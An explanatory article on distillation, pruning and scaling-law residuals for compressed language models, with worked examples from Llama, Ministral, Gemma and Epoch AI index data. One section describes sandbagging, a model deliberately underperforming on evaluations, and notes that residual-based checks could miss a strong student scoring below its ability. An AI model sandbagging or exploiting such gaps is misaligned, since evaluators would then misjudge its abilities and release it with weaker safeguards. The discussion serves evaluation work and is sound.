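# Why distilled and pruned language models fall below the scaling trend of their teachers

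## Teachers, students, pruned models and scaling trends

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually come in several sizes. The biggest is normally the most capable and the most expensive to run, while the smaller ones are used on phones and laptops and by customers with many requests. Developers often make the small models from the large ones because that can cost much less than training each from scratch. Models made this way sometimes score lower or higher than expected from their size or training, depending on the test and on what they are compared with.

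The largest model in Meta's Llama 3.1 family has 405 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Two months after announcing that family, Meta added two text-only models small enough to run on a phone, with about 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. Meta reports in its announcement, *Llama 3.2* (2024), that it made both by pruning the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, then trained them to reproduce the outputs of the 8-billion and 70-billion models. It did not name the 405-billion-parameter model as a teacher.

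Meta's model card, *Llama-3.2-1B*, compares the new 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter models with the 8-billion model they were cut from. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing earns about 25%, the raw 8-billion model scored 66.7%, the 3-billion model 58% and the 1-billion model 32.2%. After further training as chat assistants, and under slightly different scoring, the 8-billion model scored 69.4% and the 1-billion model 49.3%, so the gap between them shrank from about 34 points to 20. A model with an eighth of the parameters should score lower, so neither gap proves that anything went wrong in the compression. Working out how much lower it should score requires a measure of prediction error and a trend fitted to many models.

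### Next-token prediction and cross-entropy loss

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that the token that came next in real text gets a higher probability.

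Suppose a training document contains "She poured herself a cup of tea". If the model gives "tea" a probability of 0.49 at that point, its penalty is −ln 0.49, or 0.71. Had it given "tea" only 0.02, the penalty would be 3.91. The **cross-entropy loss** is the average of these penalties over all positions in a text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}} = \text{average over } n \text{ of } \; -\ln p(x_n \mid x_1,\dots,x_{n-1})$$

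where $x_n$ is the token that really occurs at position $n$. Lower is better, and to compare models fairly researchers compute the loss on text held out of training.

The loss can't fall to zero, because real text has many places where more than one word could come next. If people who begin that sentence end it with "tea" half the time and "coffee" the other half, the best possible model gives each a probability of 0.5 and still has an average penalty of 0.69.

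### Distillation

In **distillation**, a small model, the **student**, trains on the output of a larger or stronger one, the **teacher**. The version that Meta used compares probabilities directly. At each position of some training text, the teacher computes its probabilities for the next token, and the student's training target is that whole set of probabilities as well as, or instead of, the single token in the document. He, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, give the usual form of the loss. With λ in place of their α, it is

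$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}} + \lambda\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_T^{(\tau)} \,\|\, p_S^{(\tau)}\big)$$

Here $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between them. The mixing weight λ runs from 0, which is ordinary training on the document, to 1, where the student is trained only to match the teacher's probabilities and not to predict the document's own next token.

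The temperature τ divides the logits before the softmax. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities, which makes the unlikely token's probability easier for the student to learn. For example, if a teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 at τ = 1, it gives them about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09 at τ = 2. The factor τ² offsets the weaker training signal that flattening produces.

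Developers often choose the simplest settings. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) used λ = 1, the distillation term alone, and a temperature of τ = 1 in its main experiments, after checks found that the best mixture was not statistically significantly better than λ = 1 and that τ = 1 gave the best students. Mistral reports in *Ministral 3* (2026) that the distillation term alone beat the mixtures it tried. Researchers have not settled why a teacher's probabilities help at all. One explanation that Busbridge and colleagues mention is that the ratios between the probabilities of wrong answers carry information. If the next word in the text is "tea", a teacher that rates "coffee" far above "gravel" gives the student information that the correct word alone does not provide.

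Handling a probability for every token is cumbersome when the vocabulary is large. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a shortcut that Google DeepMind's Gemma Team used when distilling every size of Gemma 3. At each position, the team sampled 256 of the vocabulary's 262,000 tokens, favouring tokens to which the teacher gave higher probabilities. It then set the teacher's probabilities for all other tokens to zero and rescaled the remaining probabilities.

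### Forward and reverse KL

The KL divergence isn't symmetric, and the direction decides which mistakes cost the student most. **Forward KL** averages over what the teacher considers likely:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_T \| p_S) = \sum_v p_T(v) \ln \frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)}$$

**Reverse KL** swaps the two distributions, so that it averages over what the student considers likely:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_S \| p_T) = \sum_v p_S(v) \ln \frac{p_S(v)}{p_T(v)}$$

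An invented example with three tokens shows the difference. After "She poured herself a cup of", the teacher splits its probability almost evenly between "tea" and "coffee" and leaves a little for "gravel". Neither student can match the teacher's distribution exactly. The first spreads its probability too widely, and the second puts almost all of its probability on "tea".

| | tea | coffee | gravel | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
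|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | | |
| Spread-out student | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| Narrow student | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.40 |

For the spread-out student, the forward KL terms are 0.49 ln(0.49/0.35) = 0.165 for "tea", the same for "coffee", and 0.02 ln(0.02/0.30) = −0.054 for "gravel", which sum to 0.28. The student's 30% chance of answering "gravel" barely affects the sum, because the teacher's probability of 0.02 multiplies that term. In reverse KL the student's own 0.30 multiplies it, and "gravel" alone adds 0.81. The narrow student instead neglects "coffee", for which forward KL penalizes it by 0.89. Reverse KL penalizes a student only lightly for omitting a good answer.

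So forward KL is lower for the first student, and reverse KL is lower for the second. A student with enough capacity to copy the teacher perfectly would bring both to zero, so the choice between them would not matter. Small students lack that capacity, so the direction of the KL affects which part of the teacher's behaviour they lose.

### Teacher-written text and on-policy distillation

A developer can also have the teacher write text, such as answers to questions, and train the student on it with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. Unlike direct matching, this requires neither access to the teacher's probabilities nor a shared vocabulary, but it gives the student less information. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) contrasts written answers, which record only the token the teacher picked at each step, with logits, which expose its whole distribution. If the teacher completed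 the same sentence thousands of times, the shares of "tea" and "coffee" would approach its probabilities, so training on unfiltered samples is a noisier way of minimising forward KL.

Mistral fine-tuned its smallest Ministral 3 model, which has 3 billion parameters, on single-token targets from examples that included worked reasoning. The resulting model was wordy, repetitive and prone to answers that never ended. Training it to match the full probabilities of another Mistral model, Magistral Small 1.2, reduced the wordiness and made the later stages of training more stable.

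Both methods train the student on text it did not write. In use, the student continues its own text, so an early mistake can lead to a context its training did not cover. **On-policy distillation** addresses this by having the student generate the training text while the teacher supplies target probabilities for each token. The teacher can then correct the student in the contexts that follow its own mistakes. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* uses fixed text instead, partly because having the student generate text during training would have substantially increased the computation per step.

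### Pruning

In **pruning**, the developer removes whole layers, attention heads (the components that relate one position in the text to others) or slices of the internal matrices from the large model, while trying to keep the parts that matter most for the output. This usually damages the model, so the developer then retrains it. In the Llama and Ministral cases, the developers did this by distillation from the larger model. A **compressed variant** is a smaller model produced by distillation, pruning or both.

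Meta pruned its 8-billion-parameter model in a single step. Mistral worked in stages, pruning the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small 3.1 to 14 billion parameters, then 8, then 3, and retraining after each cut with the 24-billion parent as the teacher. Pruning is attractive because it lowers the cost of training. Mistral reports using between 1 and 3 trillion training tokens for these models, compared with 15 trillion for Llama 3 and 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3. These counts somewhat understate the training behind the pruned models, because their starting weights come from a parent that was already trained.

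### The scaling law and the residual

Loss falls in a regular way as models grow and train on more text. A **scaling trend** is a curve fitted to many models that captures this regularity. The standard curve for models without a teacher, which researchers call the supervised scaling law, has the following form in the notation of Busbridge and colleagues:

$$L(N,D) = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

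$L$ is the cross-entropy loss the law predicts, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the irreducible error, the part of the loss that no model can remove because language is partly unpredictable. The term with $A$ accounts for the model's finite size and shrinks as $N$ grows, at a rate set by the exponent α. The term with $B$ accounts for the finite amount of training text and shrinks as $D$ grows, at a rate set by β. The exponent γ determines how the two terms combine. The 2022 Chinchilla study by Hoffmann and colleagues fixed γ at 1, but Busbridge and colleagues got a significantly better fit by leaving it free.

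Researchers estimate all six constants from data rather than deriving them from theory. They train a set of models, record $N$, $D$ and $L$ for each, and look for the values that fit best. The set has to vary size and training text separately, because if every model trains on the same number of tokens per parameter, researchers can't separate the effects of the two. Busbridge and colleagues used models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and got predictions that were off by about 1% or less.

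The parameter count $N$ excludes the embedding parameters, which make up the table that converts tokens into the vectors a model computes with. This makes little difference for a large model, but in Gemma 3 1B the table has 302 million parameters and the rest of the model has 698 million, so excluding the table reduces the model's plotted size by almost a third.

A **residual** is a model's measured score minus the score that the trend predicts, so a negative residual means that the model is below trend. This example uses invented constants: $E$ = 1.8, $A$ = 250, $B$ = 400, α = β = 0.3 and γ = 1. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, the size term is 0.50 and the data term is 0.20, so the law predicts a loss of 2.50. If a distilled model of that size, trained on that many tokens, has a measured loss of 2.60, its residual is 2.50 − 2.60 = −0.10. The subtraction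 is reversed for loss because a lower loss is better, so a negative residual still means that the model is below trend.

Under the same constants, an ordinary model trained on the same text would reach 2.60 with only about 540 million parameters. The distilled model therefore performs like an ordinary model little more than half its size, even though the gap is only 0.10. Whether −0.10 is a real shortfall depends on how tightly ordinary models cluster around the curve. It needs an explanation if the law is typically off by 1%, or 0.025 here, but not if ordinary models scatter by 0.10 either way.

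Benchmark residuals are calculated the same way, but without the change of sign. A model that scores 55% where the trend predicts 61% has a residual of −6 points. A residual is always relative to a particular trend, so the same model can have a negative residual against one trend and a positive one against another.

### Why evaluators look at negative residuals

**Sandbagging** is when a model deliberately underperforms on an evaluation. The danger is that evaluators mistake the low score for a real limit, when the model still has the ability and may show it in use.

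Scores below the scaling trend matter to people who test models for dangerous abilities, because a low score can be grounds for releasing a model with fewer safeguards. A model that deliberately underperforms on a test, or sandbags, should score below the trend and so leave a negative residual, if the trend is sound and the model would otherwise have scored near it. Testers can check for a negative residual using test scores and a few facts about the model's size and training, without examining its internals. But a student that lost some of its teacher's knowledge in compression can also leave a negative residual without sandbagging.

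Compressed variants also tend to get less direct testing. Meta assessed the risk that Llama would help with chemical and biological weapons on the 70-billion and 405-billion models, and applied the result to the 1-billion and 3-billion ones as "smaller and less capable derivatives". The Gemma Team likewise argues that testing a more capable model thoroughly is often enough assurance for less capable ones. This is reasonable as long as the small model is weaker at whatever matters, but it may not be weaker at everything. In Mistral's own comparison of raw models, the 3-billion Ministral answered 59.2% of the trivia questions in TriviaQA, well below its 24-billion parent's 79.3%, but scored 60.1% on the MATH benchmark of competition problems, above the parent's 55.8%.

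## Which trend a model is said to fall below

The 3-billion-parameter Ministral counts as weak on some tests and strong on others. Whether a model falls below trend also depends on the trend it is compared with. A trend can predict a model's score from its parameter count, training compute, release date or scores on other tests.

To illustrate the differences, this section uses a hypothetical student with 8 billion parameters, trained on 1 trillion tokens. Its target probabilities come from a teacher with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens.

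### Score against parameters

A trend plotted against parameter count is useful to someone who has a fixed amount of memory and wants the best model that fits. The student is then compared with other 8-billion-parameter models and should usually land above the trend, because it learns from the extra information in the teacher's probabilities and the horizontal axis doesn't account for the compute used for the teacher.

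That advantage shrinks as the amount of training text grows. Busbridge and colleagues compared students with ordinary models of the same size and token count, and found that distillation gave the lower loss when tokens were scarce, but ordinary training did when they were plentiful. Larger students needed more tokens before ordinary training overtook distillation. Given enough text, an ordinary model can reach the best solution its size allows, whereas a student reaches it only with the optimal teacher. Their experiments stopped at 512 billion tokens, so any claim about which method gives the lower loss at 1 trillion is an extrapolation.

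Trends based only on size also ignore how much text each model was trained on. In a 2026 edition of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, Llama 2 7B scores 98 and Llama 3 8B scores 116. The two are almost the same size, but Meta used nearly nine times as much compute to train the newer one. The Llama 3 entry is also a chat-trained version, which may explain part of the gap. The invented student could score between the two models and be called above or below trend depending on which of them had more influence on the fitted trend.

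Some researchers use a single ratio, called capability density, to describe where a model falls relative to the size trend. But recall of rare facts has its own size trend, and a student model that is above trend on average may not be above the trend for rare facts.

### Score against training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that went into a model. It seems a fairer basis than size because it covers both the parameters and the text. For a distilled model, though, someone has to decide whose compute to count. Busbridge and colleagues write the cost as

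$$\text{FLOP} \approx 3F(N_S)D_S + F(N_T)\left(\delta^{\text{Lgt}} D_S + \delta^{\text{Pre}}\, 3D_T\right)$$

$N_S$ and $N_T$ are the parameter counts of the student and the teacher, and $D_S$ and $D_T$ are the numbers of tokens each is trained on. $F(N)$ is the compute needed to run a model of size $N$ forward over one token, roughly $2N$ operations. Training takes three times as much compute per token as running the model forward, because it also requires a backward pass through the layers to adjust the parameters. The teacher only runs forward on the student's text, so that term has no factor of 3.

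The two δ's are switches. Setting $\delta^{\text{Lgt}}$ to 1 counts the cost of computing the teacher's probabilities, and setting $\delta^{\text{Pre}}$ to 1 counts the cost of training the teacher. Either can take a value in between if several students share the expense. The approximation $F(N) \approx 2N$ is too crude for the small models with long contexts that Busbridge and colleagues studied, and they add correction terms, but it is good enough here:

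- Student training: 3 × 2 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 4.8 × 10²² FLOP.
- Teacher inference: 2 × (70 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP.
- Teacher training: 3 × 2 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Running the teacher takes almost three times as much compute as training the student, and training the teacher takes far more than both together. The total is about 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 135 times the compute used to train the student alone.

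Suppose that scores rise by 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute and that the trend predicts 50 points at 4.8 × 10²² FLOP. Multiplying the compute by 135 raises the prediction by 10 × log₁₀ 135, or about 21 points, to 71. A student that scores 60 is then 10 points above the trend if the analyst counts the smaller amount of compute, but about 11 points below it if the analyst counts the larger amount.

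| Compute counted | $\delta^{\text{Lgt}}$ | $\delta^{\text{Pre}}$ | Multiple of student's share | Predicted score | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student training only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50 | +10 |
| With teacher inference | 1 | 0 | 3.9 | 56 | +4 |
| With inference and a tenth of teacher training | 1 | 0.1 | 17 | 62 | −2 |
| With teacher training, inference free | 0 | 1 | 132 | 71 | −11 |
| Everything | 1 | 1 | 135 | 71 | −11 |

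The row that counts a tenth of the teacher's training applies when a developer makes ten students from one teacher. The row that counts no teacher inference applies when a developer stores the teacher's probabilities and reuses them for many students.

If none of the teacher's compute is counted, a compressed variant should be above the compute trend, for the same reason that it is usually above the size trend. It should be below the compute trend if the teacher's training is counted. Busbridge and colleagues searched for the best way to split a fixed compute budget between teacher and student. Whenever the budget had to cover the teacher's training, the best student had a higher loss than an ordinary model of the same size trained with the whole budget. They think this should be expected, since otherwise training a teacher first would beat training directly on the text with the same compute.

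The assumed slope is close to that of one real case. On Epoch AI's index, Llama 3.1 8B scores 115.5 points with an estimated 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, and the 405-billion-parameter version scores 129.1 with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a slope of 9 points per tenfold increase in compute. But the slope is about 12 between the 8-billion and 70-billion models and only 5 between the 70-billion and 405-billion ones. Counting all of the teacher's training compute would therefore raise the expected score by 11 to 26 points, depending on the slope used.

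The right way to count compute depends on the purpose. A developer deciding whether to distil should count the teacher's training if no teacher exists yet, and can leave it out if one does. An evaluator looking for an unexpectedly low score has to count a new model's compute in the same way as that of the models that make up the trend. In practice, evaluators usually count only the student's own compute, because people outside the developer often can't estimate the rest. A good student then has a positive residual, so it could score several points below its ability on a test and still lie above the trend.

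### The average model and the best attainable score

Two analysts can agree on the compute and still disagree about the residual, because one curve goes through the middle of the data and the other runs along its upper edge. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, fitted curves along the upper edge. They used about 5,000 existing evaluations of open models and more than 2,000 of their own, on six benchmarks. For each benchmark they estimated a capability boundary, the score that 98% of models with a given amount of compute do not exceed:

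$$q(z) = y_0 + L\,\sigma(a + \beta z)$$

Here $z$ is the base-10 logarithm of compute and σ is the sigmoid function, which rises from 0 to 1. The curve therefore starts at a floor of $y_0$, rises with compute and levels off at $y_0 + L$.

An ordinary fit penalizes a curve equally for passing above or below a point. Zhang and colleagues instead fit a boundary using a smoothed version of the pinball loss. For a 98% boundary, the pinball loss is 0.98 per unit of distance for a model above the curve and 0.02 for a model below it. One model 10 points above the curve adds as much to the loss as 49 models 10 points below it, so the fitted curve has only about 2% of the models above it.

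Models therefore normally score below such a boundary. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the boundary is 54% on the hardest MATH problems (MATH Lvl 5) and 42% on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA. A model with that much compute that scores 45% on MATH Lvl 5 is 9 points below the boundary but might still be well above the average. Whether a model is unusually weak depends on how far it falls below the average, relative to the usual scatter around it.

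Zhang and colleagues prefer the 98% level to the highest observed score because a single score can be misleading. One fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B, whose name begins with "Benchmaxx", scored 48% on the MATH problems, while the next best model on the same base scored 8%. They did not investigate why, but they note that overfitting to a benchmark or leaked test questions can produce unusually high scores.

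Their way of counting compute also favours compressed variants. They plot each model at the pre-training compute of its *base model*, the model before any chat or reasoning training. An 8-billion-parameter base model fine-tuned on solutions written by a much stronger teacher is therefore plotted at the base model's compute, and the teacher's compute is not counted. Such students should lie above the average fit, and the best of them help to set the boundary. Some of the base models are themselves compressed variants. At least 125 of the leaderboard entries descend from Llama 3.2 1B or 3B, which Meta made by pruning and distillation, so the trend is partly fitted to the kind of model that one might want to judge against it.

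For four of the six benchmarks, a boundary fitted to one period held for the next, with the share of models under it within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. The MATH boundary kept moving up, so a student with the same score can be above last year's boundary and below this year's. Base models scored close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, but far below it on MATH and on following instructions. A base model would therefore seem far below trend in mathematics only because it had not been trained further.

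Including compute improves this fit less than one might expect from the smooth curves. When Zhang and colleagues tested their boundaries on later models, the coverage was off by 2.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that doesn't depend on compute.

Studies of this kind, which draw trends through models that other people have trained, follow the "observational scaling laws" of Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024). In their account, model families share a small number of underlying abilities and differ in how efficiently they turn compute into those abilities. A family trained on synthetic data (text written by other models) would therefore count as efficient. That is fair if we count only the compute its developer used, but some of the apparent efficiency comes from compute that someone else put into the models that wrote the text.

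Microsoft's Phi-4, which trained on a large share of synthetic text, shows how big the effect can be. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 9.3 × 10²³ FLOP, a little less than that of Llama 3.1 8B. The line through the 8-billion and 405-billion Llama 3.1 models predicts a score of about 114.5 for that much compute, and Phi-4 has 131.2, a residual of nearly +17. Phi-4 also came out five months after the Llama 3.1 models, and better selection of ordinary text may have helped, so the whole residual can't be attributed to its teachers.

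### Score against release date

Developers often release a flagship model alongside one or more cheaper models with fewer parameters. These cheaper models should fall below a trend of score against release date drawn through the same developer's flagships, because the trend doesn't account for model size. The scores below are from the same Epoch AI index, in an edition whose newest models date from May 2026.

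| Flagship | Sibling | Flagship score | Sibling score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | GPT-4o mini | 128.9 | 127.0 | 1.9 |
| o1-preview | o1-mini | 136.0 | 136.7 | −0.7 |
| Grok 3 | Grok 3 mini | 139.2 | 141.2 | −2.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | 137.6 | 135.9 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 nano | 137.6 | 130.9 | 6.7 |
| o3 | o4-mini | 147.3 | 146.9 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (June 2025) | 146.7 | 140.4 | 6.3 |
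| GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini | 150.0 | 145.6 | 4.4 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 nano | 150.0 | 141.0 | 9.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 149.9 | 143.1 | 6.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 153.4 | 150.9 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini | 156.1 | 148.7 | 7.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 nano | 156.1 | 146.2 | 9.9 |

The sibling scores lower in 11 of the 13 pairs, and wherever OpenAI released both a mini and a nano version, the nano is further behind. The uncertainty intervals overlap in every pair. For example, Epoch AI's interval is 146 to 158 for GPT-5 and 142 to 152 for GPT-5 mini. Some of the gaps may still be real, because part of the uncertainty probably concerns the scale itself and would move both scores together, but a difference of one or two points in a single pair means little.

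Factors other than size and distillation could plausibly explain the two exceptions. Epoch AI tested Grok 3 mini with high reasoning effort, which let the model write out long workings before answering, and lists no such setting for Grok 3. The o1-mini model leads o1-preview by only 0.7 points, far less than the uncertainty in either score.

A residual on this trend can be large. A straight line from GPT-5 (August 2025) to GPT-5.5 (April 2026) rises by about one point a month and predicts 157 for mid-March 2026, when GPT-5.4 mini came out with 148.7. The residual is about −8, which puts the mini model slightly behind the flagship of seven months earlier. This isn't evidence that compression damaged it, because the index lists neither a teacher nor the training compute for any of these models, and a small model that OpenAI had trained from scratch would probably have fallen below the flagships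 too. Comparing small models with earlier small models is more informative. OpenAI's mini models went from 127.0 in July 2024 to 135.9, 145.6 and then 148.7, and a new one that fell well short of that series would need an explanation.

### One skill against the others

The remaining trend predicts a model's score on one test from its scores on others. It needs no size, compute or date, which makes it useful when a developer discloses none of them. Zhang and colleagues fitted one between two mathematics tests, using MATH-500 to predict the score on AIME 2025, a harder set of competition problems:

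$$\text{logit}(y) = \alpha + \beta\,\text{logit}(m) + \gamma\, I$$

The logit of a score $p$ is $\ln(p/(1 - p))$, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100% so that a straight line fits better. $y$ is the AIME score and $m$ is the MATH-500 score. $I$ is 1 for models released after the AIME questions became public and 0 for others, so a positive $\gamma$ would suggest that newer models had seen the questions in training. Across 90 models, $\gamma$ was positive but not statistically significant (p-value 0.15).

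With invented constants α = −1.5 and β = 1, a model that scores 90% on MATH-500 should score about 67% on AIME. If it scores 50% on AIME instead, its residual is −17 points, regardless of its size. To study compression, a researcher could set the indicator to 1 for compressed variants and check whether γ is negative.

A compressed variant can fall on either side of such a trend, depending on which skill the analyst predicts. Small models have nearly caught up with large ones in mathematics but remain well behind in knowledge. When Zhang and colleagues added model size and release date to their boundary, the best attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters at the end of their period was 94% on the hardest MATH problems but only 52% on MMLU-Pro. A small student should therefore fall above a trend that predicts mathematics from knowledge, and below one that predicts knowledge from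 mathematics. Small models trained without a teacher may have a similar profile, so a fair test of compression would fit the trend to small models only.

There is also some evidence that differences in profile are largely separate from scale. Zhang and colleagues found that three underlying factors explained about 95% of the variation in benchmark scores between models, and only one of them rose clearly with compute. Training compute therefore does not reliably predict a model's position on the others.

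### Losses outside the headline score

All of these trends depend on the choice of tests. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, argues that the usual tests miss much of what a student has lost. When a student nearly matches its teacher on the main benchmark, readers tend to assume that it also matches the teacher's other relevant abilities. Wang calls this the retention assumption and points out that the benchmark result does not justify it, because distillation constrains the student only on the outputs that the developer compares and on the kinds of input in the training text.

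To make such a loss measurable, Wang defines it as

$$\Delta_c = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_c}\left[\, d_c\big(\phi_c(T,x),\, \phi_c(S,x)\big) \right]$$

Here $c$ is an ability, such as knowing when an answer is uncertain, and $\mathcal{D}_c$ is a set of inputs on which that ability matters. $\phi_c$ is an observable property of the teacher $T$ or the student $S$, and $d_c$ measures how far apart their values of $\phi_c$ are. Suppose the teacher and student give the same answers to a set of ambiguous questions, so their accuracy is identical, but the teacher is 60% confident on average and the student 95%. If $d_c$ is the absolute difference in confidence and the student is more confident on every question, the loss is 0.35.

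The most direct evidence Wang cites is a 2025 study of language models for code by Awal, Rochan and Roy, who rewrote programs without changing their behaviour and checked whether student and teacher still responded alike. Wang reports that they found behavioural discrepancies of up to 62% that accuracy scores had missed, and that under adversarial attack the students' performance fell by up to 285% more than their teachers'. Wang also cites work in which training on a teacher's responses weakened a student's resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Other studies Wang cites found that a student does not automatically inherit its teacher's calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, and that distillation alone gives limited protection to people whose private data the teacher trained on.

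Wang proposes that papers on distillation include a short loss statement giving the intended use, the abilities that matter for it beyond the main score, how the developer tested them, and why any remaining losses are acceptable. Critics could object that the extra testing is expensive and that a teacher is hard to measure when outsiders can reach it only through its answers. Wang replies that developers should test what matters for the intended use and admit what they could not test, with no universal threshold. Critics could also object that some differences from the teacher are improvements, such as refusing fewer harmless requests. Wang accepts this and asks authors to say which differences they intended.

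Wang's position paper can establish that matching headline scores don't prove matching abilities, because one good counterexample is enough and the code study provides it. But Wang ran no new experiments, the code study's figures are worst cases, and Wang describes the paper's checklist of 50 publications as not being a systematic meta-analysis, so the paper can't show how often students lose something important, or how much they lose.

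Wang's losses are also differences between a student and its teacher, not residuals from a scaling trend. An 8-billion-parameter student may be more overconfident than its 70-billion-parameter teacher, but an 8-billion-parameter model trained without a teacher may be too. To attribute the difference to distillation, a researcher would need to train that second model on the same text and compare it with the student.

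## How a distilled model's loss depends on its teacher

Whether a student does better or worse than an ordinary model of its size depends partly on its teacher. In what they believe is the largest controlled study of distillation, Busbridge and colleagues fitted a scaling law that predicts a student's cross-entropy loss from its size, its number of training tokens and its teacher's loss. Comparing this prediction with that of the scaling law for supervised training shows whether the model would have done better without a teacher.

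### The experiments

The models share one architecture and range from 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. They were trained on up to 512 billion tokens from the English part of C4, a public collection of web pages. The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities, on a different portion of C4 than the teacher.

Most of the runs belong to two sets of experiments. In the first, six teachers of 198 million to 7.75 billion parameters each taught many students. Within each of four compute budgets, larger students trained on less text. These runs show how a student's size and amount of training text affect its loss under a given teacher. The second set fixed the students at four sizes from 198 million to 1.82 billion parameters and varied the teachers in the same way. A smaller third set paired ten teachers with students of five sizes over a wide range of token counts. The distillation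 law is based on 697 student runs in all, and the supervised law on 73 ordinary runs.

In the runs with fixed students, the teacher's loss predicted the student's loss better than the teacher's size did. The students' losses form a separate curve for each teacher budget when plotted against the teacher's size, but a single smooth curve when plotted against the teacher's loss. A small teacher trained on a lot of text and a large one trained on less produced equally good students if the two teachers had the same loss. This is plausible because the teacher affects the student only through its probabilities, and two models with the same architecture, kind of training text and loss probably give similar probabilities. A developer with two equally good teachers can therefore use the smaller one, which costs less to run.

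The law's predictions are usually within about 1% of the measured loss. The error stayed that small when Busbridge and colleagues fitted the law only to students with losses above 2.3 and used it to predict lower losses.

### The formula

The law has the form

$$L_S = L_T + g_1\, g_2\, g_3$$

with the three factors

$$g_1 = 1/L_T^{c_0}, \qquad g_2 = \left(1+\rho^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}, \qquad g_3 = \left(A'/N_S^{\alpha'} + B'/D_S^{\beta'}\right)^{\gamma'}$$

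$L_S$ is the student's loss and $L_T$ is the teacher's, both measured on real text. $\tilde L_S$ is the loss that the supervised law predicts for an ordinary model with the student's number of parameters, $N_S$, and training tokens, $D_S$. The ratio ρ is $L_T/(d_1 \tilde L_S)$, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the data.

The student's loss is the teacher's loss plus an imitation gap, which is the product of three factors. One of them has the same form as the supervised scaling law and shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more text. An infinitely capable student would reduce this factor to zero and match the teacher exactly.

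The first factor, $1/L_T^{c_0}$, grows as the teacher's loss falls, so a better teacher is harder to imitate. The middle factor compares the teacher's loss with $\tilde L_S$, the loss the student could achieve alone. With the fitted constants, this factor is about 0.1 when the two losses are equal, 0.5 when the teacher's loss is 10% lower, and close to 1 when the teacher's loss is much lower. A student can therefore copy a weak teacher almost perfectly but falls well short of a strong one. Busbridge and colleagues call the relationship a broken power law because it bends between these two regimes.

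The imitation gap is always positive, so the formula always gives a student a higher loss than its teacher. In the experiments, some students reached a lower loss than their teacher when the teacher was weak, the student was larger, and the student was trained on a moderate amount of text. With more text, their loss rose back towards the teacher's.

### One student under three teachers

The example below uses a student with 198 million parameters, one of the sizes in the study, and 128 billion tokens. The fitted constants of the supervised law are $E$ = 1.220, $A$ = 3355, $B$ = 18186, α = 0.408, β = 0.431 and γ = 0.452. For an ordinary model of this size on this much text, they give

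$$\tilde L_S = 1.220 + (1.382 + 0.297)^{0.452} = 2.48$$

The distillation law's constants are $A'$ = 2243, $B'$ = 24181, α′ = 0.321, β′ = 0.637, γ′ = 0.764, $c_0$ = 2.549, $c_1$ = 522.6, $d_1$ = 1.315 and $f_1$ = 0.090. The last factor of the imitation gap is then (4.871 + 0.002) to the power 0.764, or 3.35, for every teacher. The teacher sizes in the table come from solving the supervised law for the stated losses, assuming 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb.

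| | Weak teacher | Well-matched teacher | Too-strong teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate size | 0.4 billion | 2.4 billion | 16 billion |
| Teacher's loss | 2.60 | 2.20 | 1.90 |
| First factor | 0.088 | 0.134 | 0.195 |
| Middle factor | 0.028 | 0.561 | 0.892 |
| Last factor | 3.35 | 3.35 | 3.35 |
| Imitation gap | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Student's loss | 2.61 | 2.45 | 2.48 |

The student copies the weak teacher almost exactly, so it ends up with a higher loss than if it had trained alone. With the well-matched teacher, its loss is 2.45, slightly better than the 2.48 of ordinary training. The strongest teacher's loss is 0.30 lower than the well-matched teacher's, but the imitation gap grows by 0.33, so the student's loss rises back to 2.48.

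An error of 1% is about 0.025 here, nearly as large as the difference between the last two students, so the example alone would be poor evidence that a teacher can be too strong. Busbridge and colleagues have better evidence from their runs, in which they saw the students' losses fall and then rise again as the teachers improved.

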